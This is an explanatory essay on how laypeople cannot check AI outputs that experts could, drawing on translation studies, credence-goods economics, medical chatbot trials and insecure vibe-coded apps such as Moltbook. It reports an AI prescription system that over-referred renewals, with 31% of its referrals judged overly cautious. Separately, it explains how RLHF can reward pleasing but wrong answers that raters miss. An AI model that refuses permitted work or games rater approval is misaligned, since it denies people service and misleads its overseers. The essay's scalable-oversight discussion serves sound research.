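# When AI outputs can be verified by experts but not by ordinary users

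## What it means for only experts to be able to check an answer

People ask AI systems for translations, medical advice, computer programs and other things they could not have produced themselves, and often they cannot tell whether the result is right. Someone with the relevant training may be able to tell in a minute. For example, a person who reads both languages can compare a translation with the original and see the mistake, while a person who reads only one of them must decide whether to trust a sentence that looks fine.

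*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington had to make decisions using machine translations. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building to find something she had lost. The visitor read a message in Spanish with a machine translation into English, rated the translation, and picked which of two pictures matched the place. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which meant a decorated floor near an elevator. The translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", and so pointed to a wall of sticky notes. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error the researchers had planted. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed changes of meaning. The ratings from visitors with no Spanish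 showed no sign that they had noticed any errors, even the clumsy English, which native English speakers had caught in a pilot test. Only 36 visitors had good Spanish and 63 had none, but the pattern is clear enough. Many of those without Spanish went along with the translation even though they didn't believe it, because they had no other way to decide.

An output is *expert-checkable* if a trained person can find its errors with reasonable time and tools, and *lay-checkable* if a person without that training can do the same. The *verification gap* is the difference between how reliably experts and non-experts tell right outputs from wrong ones. The museum translations were expert-checkable but, for most visitors, not lay-checkable. There is no gap when everyone can check an output, such as the sum on a restaurant bill, or when no one can.

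Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the task and the time available. A surgeon who can judge a diagnosis is a layperson when checking code. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person's chance of carrying out a check correctly as depending on effort, expertise and the mental load of the check, with fatigue limiting how many checks the person can do. Nearly anyone can compare two entries in a schedule, but even a specialist may be unable to check a long proof in a single reading. A programmer with five minutes to check a thousand lines of code may effectively be a layperson.

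Tools can also help ordinary users check answers that otherwise only experts could check. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translations, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of help. Highlighting the suspect words made no significant difference. A written assessment from a language model improved the decisions, and so did translating the Spanish back into English. The largest gains came from a table of questions about the text, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation, so that someone who knew only English could see a mismatch. Highlights and written assessments, which judge the translation directly, also led more people to abandon correct decisions. Across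 the study, participants were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones.

### The gap in numbers

That lopsidedness matters. Suppose, for example, that an AI system gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. A layperson reviewing them catches 2 of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5 right ones. An expert reviewing the same 100 catches 9 of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 1 right one.

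| Who reviews | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (accept everything) | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Layperson | 85 | 8 | 8.6% |
| Expert | 89 | 1 | 1.1% |

The answers the layperson accepts are barely more reliable than the full set, and the layperson has rejected five good ones. If accepting a good answer and rejecting a bad one both count as correct decisions, the layperson gets 87 of the 100 right. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have got 90 right.

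In computer science, a check is *sound* if it rarely accepts false claims and *complete* if it rarely rejects true ones. The layperson's check is fairly complete but very unsound. Neither property is useful alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything never accepts a false claim.

The figures also depend on how good the AI is. If it improves until only one answer in 100 is wrong, and the layperson's habits stay the same, the layperson will discard about 27 good answers for each error caught, up from two and a half. That might be worthwhile if the error is a lethal dose and discarding a good answer only means asking again, but for most questions it would not be.

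### Credence goods

Economists encountered this problem in car repair and medicine. In 1970 Phillip Nelson divided a product's qualities into search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience qualities, which a buyer discovers through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are "expensive to judge even after purchase". Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, find all three in a restaurant meal. The diner reads the price before ordering and learns by eating whether the dish is tasty, but cannot verify even afterwards that the ingredients were organic. A laboratory could test the vegetables, so Darby and Karni's word "expensive" fits the point that checking takes time and tools.

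Customers often can't tell from driving a repaired car whether they got the right repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. A new engine and a small adjustment may both put the car back on the road, and the driver cannot feel the difference. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways for this to go wrong. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or provide a cheap service and bill for an expensive one (overcharging). They begin with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, which guards against overcharging,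 but it guards against overtreatment only if the customer can tell a worn part from a sound one.

There is some evidence that a customer's knowledge changes what the expert does. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family was. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but patients' ignorance need not explain all of it, because doctors may also differ from their patients in health or in willingness to have surgery.

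Whether markets can fix this depends on the details. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices alone keep experts honest if customers are alike and are in effect committed to the expert who made the diagnosis. Customers must also be able to verify which treatment they got, or the law must make the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni model customers who differ in patience and can get a second opinion at a cost, and they find no equilibrium without fraud.

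The buyer's ignorance carries over entirely to AI, but the seller's motive may not. The theory assumes a seller who knows the truth and profits from hiding it, whereas an AI system can give a wrong answer that benefits nobody. Barring doctors from selling drugs removes a reason to overprescribe but does not prevent honest mistakes. Economists have nonetheless started to apply the theory to AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats generative AI as a supplier of expert services, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which copies of one language model play both the experts and their customers.

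### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what the buyer can reasonably believe, whereas economists mostly ask what the seller will do. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes a novice who hears two self-declared experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before choosing. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

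Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people in the field can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if an outsider can check it. Much of any expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can't check it, and the novice will also struggle to judge whether the premises support the conclusion. But the novice can watch how two experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence but is wary of it, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. His warning applies with some force to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. Asking the model to explain itself may not help. Zhang and colleagues note that the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and that explanations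 tuned for plausibility may mislead.

Counting heads looks safer, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability when it fails. Write H for the disputed claim and X for the event that the first expert believes it. The weight of that belief as evidence is the ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

If a second expert agrees (call this Y), the novice should multiply that ratio by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

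Suppose the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does. Both probabilities in the second ratio are then 1, so the agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 (0.8/0.8) for someone who follows the first expert 80% of the time, equally often whether the first expert is right or wrong. Agreement adds support only when the second person is more likely to agree with the first expert's true beliefs than with their mistakes. For example, suppose each expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds becomes 80% confident after one expert endorses the claim. Agreement from a second expert who judged independently would raise that to 94%, while a disciple's agreement would leave it at 80%. The same problem can arise when someone puts the same question to a second chatbot, since two systems trained on much the same text may well make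 the same mistakes.

Credentials have the same problem. Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a form of agreement, because certifiers pass people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the certifiers consider fundamental. If a whole field is mistaken about something, nobody can tell from its diplomas.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Such evidence stops being useful when both experts have something to gain, or when the entire discipline shares a bias.

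That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes confirm an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can judge later. In 2000, almost nobody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day everyone in the street will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows novices that she has real knowledge, as does a mechanic whose repairs keep working. In practice, though, the record can be hard to get, as it is for a juror who cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses.

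Credence goods make the difficulty worse. A track record builds up only where outsiders eventually see how things turned out, and credence qualities are by definition those where they mostly don't. If a thousand cars run after a mechanic has worked on them, that is good evidence that the mechanic can fix cars, but very little evidence of how many needed the work.

Goldman's own verdict is "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, divides the possible approaches into assessing the issue yourself and assessing the people who testify about it. Goldman chose to assess the people because novices seem to lack the training to assess the issue. Much AI research returns to assessing the issue and tries to break an answer into pieces small enough for a layperson to judge. In one method, debate, researchers deliberately recreate Goldman's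 situation by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do.

### Whether it is true and where it came from

Whether a picture or document is accurate is a separate question from who or what made it, though people confuse the two. A photograph straight from a camera can have a caption that names the wrong city, and a paragraph written by a machine can be entirely accurate. The *provenance* of a piece of media is the record of where it came from and how it has changed since. Labels that carry this record show the media's origin, but not whether its content is true. Similarly, an old part left in the trunk of a car shows that the mechanic replaced something, but not whether the car needed it.

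Where an answer comes from can still be evidence of whether it is true. Goldman compares this to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene.

### Users and raters

The harm from this gap also depends on who is judging the answer. A user decides whether to act on it, such as by taking a pill, installing a program or forwarding a picture. If the user misjudges the answer, the harm is limited to that decision. A rater scores answers for the company that develops the model, and those scores help shape every later answer.

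They do so through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In its usual form, the model writes two or more answers to the same request and a rater marks the better one. The developers collect many of these verdicts and train a second model to predict them. Then they adjust the original model over many rounds so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. This procedure measures approval, which tracks truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. Training does not penalise an error that raters regularly miss, and will favour it if it makes the answer more pleasing. The layperson in the invented example let through 8 wrong answers out of 10. Those eight mistakes mislead the person as a user, and if the person is a rater, they also become training data that marks wrong answers as good.

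A company can hire doctors to rate medical answers, which helps as long as the doctors can tell good answers from bad. *Scalable oversight* is research on methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept or reward an answer. One method is debate. In another, the judge combines answers to easier subquestions into an answer to the hard question. To test these methods, researchers need questions whose answers somebody already knows. In *sandwiching*, non-experts therefore supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model score the result.

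## Medical chatbots tried out on the public

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they ask a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. At that point no doctor has read the chatbot's answer, so the user has to decide alone whether to believe it.

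### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots for medical help. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to act out ten medical scenarios that three doctors had written. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia, anaemia and the common cold. Each scenario included irrelevant facts about the patient's habits and history, so participants had to work out which details mattered, as they would at home.

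Participants then chose which health service they needed, from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named every medical condition that had influenced their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant got credit for naming any one condition on the combined list, with no penalty for wrong ones.

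The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that doctors call red flags. The models alone chose the correct service 56.3% of the time. People with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, with no significant difference between these people and the control group. Random guessing would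 have scored 20%. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. As often happens with a credence good, they had not learned from using the chatbot how badly it had served them.

Bean and colleagues used scripts to avoid putting anyone at risk. Unlike someone acting out a script, a real patient can answer questions the script does not cover, but may also be frightened or in pain.

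### Where the right answers got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for the conditions each chatbot named. This shows at what stage the right answers were lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
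| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models did worse in conversation than when given the full scenario, apparently because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person assigned the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The chatbots also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem, and another recommended the Australian emergency number.

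Incomplete descriptions are a serious problem, but not a verification failure, because they occur before there is an answer to check. A chatbot could fix this by asking better questions, even if users got no better at telling good advice from bad.

When a chatbot had already named the right condition and the user still missed it, the failure was one of verification. Most participants could not tell which conditions fitted the symptoms, although doctors could. On average the chatbots named 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users did better than chance by less than five percentage points.

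*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Google researchers, attributes the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misleading descriptions from users. The trial's figures only partly support that. Averaged over the three models, the rate at which the right condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Some of the second drop may not reflect bad judgement, since a participant might have read the right condition and not bothered to write it down.

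The way chatbots write may also be partly to blame. *CARE-Bench* includes a reply to a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy". The reply mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The user most needs to answer the questions, but they come at the end, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

Two people in the Oxford trial had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that can kill quickly. They sent GPT-4o very similar messages, both describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

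A doctor would have known to ask about the missing detail, and would probably have worried even without it, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list. The incomplete description led GPT-4o to tell the user to lie down, which would have been sensible advice for a migraine. The user did not know that a detail was missing and had no way to recognise the advice as bad.

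A few participants found ways to check the chatbot's answers. One deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, with a kidney-stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion. Others relied on much weaker signs, including one who explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

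### Judging a finished answer

The Oxford participants had to obtain an answer as well as judge it. Other researchers have handed people finished answers, which isolates the judging.

In one experiment, 300 people who were not medical experts rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest, which physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate answers or seek medical attention they did not need. Participants trusted an accurate AI answer more when the researchers attributed it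 to a doctor.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, got a more encouraging result. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about five common problems. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Participants accepted the accurate answers 75% of the time and rejected them 14% of the time. They accepted the inaccurate ones 23% of the time, rejected them 58% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. Results varied a lot from one inaccurate answer to another.

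| Inaccurate advice about | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

People were best at rejecting bad advice about heartburn, which many of them have probably had. They did worst on headaches and chest pain, where bad advice can be fatal. But each problem had only one inaccurate answer, so the pattern may reflect how obvious each mistake was.

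These participants likely did so much better than the 300 because Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate answers on purpose. Such deliberate mistakes may be cruder than the ones chatbots ordinarily make. The two researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without having a clinician check.

A confident tone made little difference to how much participants trusted the chatbot, because they generally thought it sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Participants who felt more confident about understanding health information did not differ significantly from others in how much they trusted the advice. Disclaimers, such as a note that the advice does not replace a professional opinion, had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The 15 exchanges did not cover every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so the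 effects are hard to separate. There is still reason to expect little from disclaimers, since a warning cannot help users tell good answers from bad ones if the chatbot attaches it to both.

In a much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots on qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but if that last finding holds up, a company that trained its model on lay ratings could end up favouring worse medical answers.

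People who cannot judge an answer from its text can still check it against other sources, but few seem to. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of those 63 had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, while 30 had followed its advice. People cross-checked chatbots less often than search engines and health websites, but they also followed chatbots' advice less often, so they were not simply more gullible with chatbots. Cross-checking is also prone to confirmation bias, because a worried person may seek out whatever supports the first answer.

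### Newer chatbots

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they used are now long out of date. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI has raised this objection itself, arguing that it has since corrected some of the problems. One of the Oxford researchers replied in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions point to the same problems.

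Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. The closest study is SymptomAI, which ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 people who wanted to discuss their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user decide what to mention. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the model chose.

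Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants what diagnosis a health professional had given them and checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the ordinary one. The standard questions led to a correct suggestion in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that a chatbot can draw out the symptoms that Oxford participants left out. But the researchers scored only the chatbot's list, and did not test whether patients could pick the right diagnosis from it. The ordinary version also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by the time the study ended.

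Purpose-built symptom checkers may be even better at changing what people do. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which such a tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Patients can benefit in this way without being able to check anything, as long as the tool is usually right.

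People disagree about whether the newer tools are usually right. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, soon tested its *triage*, or advice on how urgently someone needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran each scenario in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

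ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that overall it failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A doctor would notice the contradiction, but a patient might not know that these signs require emergency care.

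OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect how people use the product. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson said that in real conversations both the user and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions, which can change the assessment of risk.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that complaint in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The Mount Sinai test resembled an exam: ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), from the message alone and without asking questions. The 52% also came from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had 16 variants, giving 64 replies. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma.

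The researchers ran the same four scenarios, without the 16 variants, on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the exam format, 17% of the replies were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer, it was 21%.

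Much of the difference came from scoring. Every free-text answer counted as a failure had been scored as category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On the symptom-only cases, the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The two AI models that scored the answers had to reduce this advice to one letter. A physician who reviewed a sample thought C was appropriate for some of these cases, so some of the apparent AI error was disagreement among doctors about the right answer.

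In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers blamed the format more strongly and suggested that natural conversation fixes the models' poor performance. They withdrew that general claim after the fuller replication. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so it may be worse than the models they tried. But they did show that a figure like 52% depends heavily on how the tester asks for the answer.

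Neither test involved laypeople. The researchers wrote the messages and judged the replies, so the results measure whether the advice was good, not whether a patient could have told. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models made the urgency depend on something they did not know, for example by telling the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was above 250. A diabetic with a meter at home can check that, whereas advice simply to wait gives the patient nothing to check.

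### Doctors who check for the patient

A doctor can check the advice on the patient's behalf. At a clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched every conversation live. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to halt a conversation under the preset safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* adds that the chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. Live supervision also seems hard to extend to millions of users, since watching a whole conversation may save a doctor little time over conducting it.

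In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or renewing controlled substances. In the first of the pilot's three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

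Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved. A second review of the approvals might have found mistakes too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

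The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician. Reviewers called 31% of the referrals made for clinical reasons overly cautious. Patients can see this kind of error. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes how its reporter tried to renew a prescription that would normally qualify, and the system refused and offered a video call with a doctor. A patient whose prescription the system wrongly renews gets the pills and may see no sign of a mistake. For the same reason, the absence of any reported serious incidents in the pilot's first three months is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Someone who stays on a drug for too long may never connect it with feeling ill. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot.

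Doctors catch far fewer wrong renewals when they move from checking every case to checking a sample. Suppose they review 10% of renewals at random and spot nine out of ten wrong ones among those they see. They then catch 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of all the wrong renewals, and the other 91% go through. If they review cases only afterwards, even the errors they catch may already have reached the patient.

Sampling is much better at measuring how often the system goes wrong. If a share p of renewals is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no wrong ones is

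(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of finding no errors in n cases falls to 5% when the error rate, p, is about 3/n. If doctors check 250 renewals and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1.2%, assuming they would have noticed any error. With 1,250 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.24%. A fault that affects one renewal in twenty will almost certainly show up in a sample of 100, and the company can then fix it for everyone. A fault that affects one in a thousand has only a 22% chance of appearing among 250 cases.

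Sources differ on what the 250 refers to. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a review of the first 250 patients as they come in and the next 1,000 afterwards. Axios reports 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. A total of 250 spread over about 190 drugs would leave many drugs with one or two checks, or none, while 250 per class would reveal a good deal about each class.

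Some errors would get past the doctors even if they reviewed every case. The physicians in Utah judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the pilot will record agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require that the system have access to the patient's existing health record, which would help catch such omissions. Similarly, a doctor who read only the Oxford participants' messages would not have known about the symptoms some of them left out, unless the doctor asked for more information.

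The AI can also sway the people who check it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI's analysis, and could then revise their answers. Accuracy rose overall, from 45.7% to 57.5%. But when someone had started with the right answer and the AI's was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. Many of those who changed their minds said they saw the AI as a reliable or expert source. The low starting score suggests that many participants were far from expert, and practising doctors might be harder to sway. A reviewer could reduce the risk by deciding on a case before seeing the AI's recommendation, although that takes longer than approving it.

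In the SymptomAI study, clinicians who read the same conversations as the AI produced less accurate lists of possible diagnoses than it did. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could not ask the patients anything, but so is anyone who reviews a transcript. When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the reviewer may therefore be the one who is wrong.

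## Software built by people who cannot read code

In *vibe coding*, a person describes a program in ordinary language, an AI system writes it, and the person judges the result mainly by running it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports that when something goes wrong, vibe coders tend to ask the AI again instead of tracking down the fault. Some are professional programmers saving time, and others have never written code. Lovable, a company whose AI builds whole applications on request, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

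Unlike a patient reading a diagnosis, the owner of a new app can test much of it immediately, for example by pressing a button to see whether it works or placing an order to see whether the confirmation arrives. But the owner cannot tell from the screen who else can read the database.

### Two apps that look the same

Suppose a piano teacher asks an AI system for a website where pupils can book lessons. When a pupil opens the site, the page sends requests to a database of names, phone numbers and lesson times. The page needs a key to send these requests, and anyone can find it in the page's code. This is normal and harmless as long as the database has an access rule, such as "show a booking only to the teacher and the pupil who made it".

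Suppose the AI writes two versions, one without the rule. In both, the page requests only the bookings that the logged-in user is supposed to see.

| What someone does | With the access rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher logs in | Sees all the bookings | Sees all the bookings |
| A pupil logs in | Sees their own bookings | Sees their own bookings |
| A stranger copies the key and asks the database for everything | Gets nothing | Gets every name and phone number |

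The teacher could click on everything, and even log in as a pupil, without finding any difference between the versions. They behave differently only when someone sends the database a request that the page never sends. A programmer could try that in a few minutes, but most piano teachers wouldn't know it was possible.

In the economists' terms, whether the booking form works is an experience quality. Whether strangers can read the bookings is a credence quality, because the site runs just as well after a leak, and a pupil who starts getting nuisance calls may never connect them with piano lessons.

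### Moltbook

Something very similar happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in early 2026. Its founder announced on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and credited AI with building the site. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors on January 31 and within minutes found a database key in the page's code. The database ran on Supabase, a popular hosting service whose keys are safe to publish if the owner has set up *row-level security*, its version of the access rule, but Moltbook had not done so.

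As a result, anyone on the internet could read and change the site's data. The Wiz researchers edited a live post to confirm that they could change it. Fortune (2026) reports that the data included thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the keys of 1.5 million agents. With an agent's key, a stranger could post under its name. Some of the messages contained keys for OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's mistake put those accounts at risk too.

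The site's owner did not notice the problem. Wiz and the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found it independently, and 404 Media reported O'Reilly's discovery. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last of four rounds of repairs was in place by 01:00. The first two rounds stopped strangers from reading the agents' keys and the private messages. Wiz then found that anyone could still edit posts and, once Moltbook had fixed that, found another exposed table with almost 30,000 email addresses. Moltbook's team learned only through Wiz's continued testing that its earlier repairs were incomplete.

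The founder may well be able to read code, since the announcement was only that AI had written the software. The case shows what can happen when nobody checks the code, whatever the reason.

Moltbook was not the first such case. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 vulnerability record, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, for sites generated by Lovable. The sites' row-level security was so weak that people could read users' data without logging in. The researchers also found a healthcare provider's live platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

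The researchers came across that platform while auditing 200 vibe-coded web applications. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of Lovable and of Anthropic's Claude Code, and kept projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were publicly accessible. Of the 200, 91% had at least one vulnerability. The researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them high or critical. The figures show that serious flaws are common in vibe-coded applications that people can already use, but they may not carry over to what non-programmers build, because all of these applications had public source code and some of their makers may have been skilled programmers.

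### What vibe coders know and what they do

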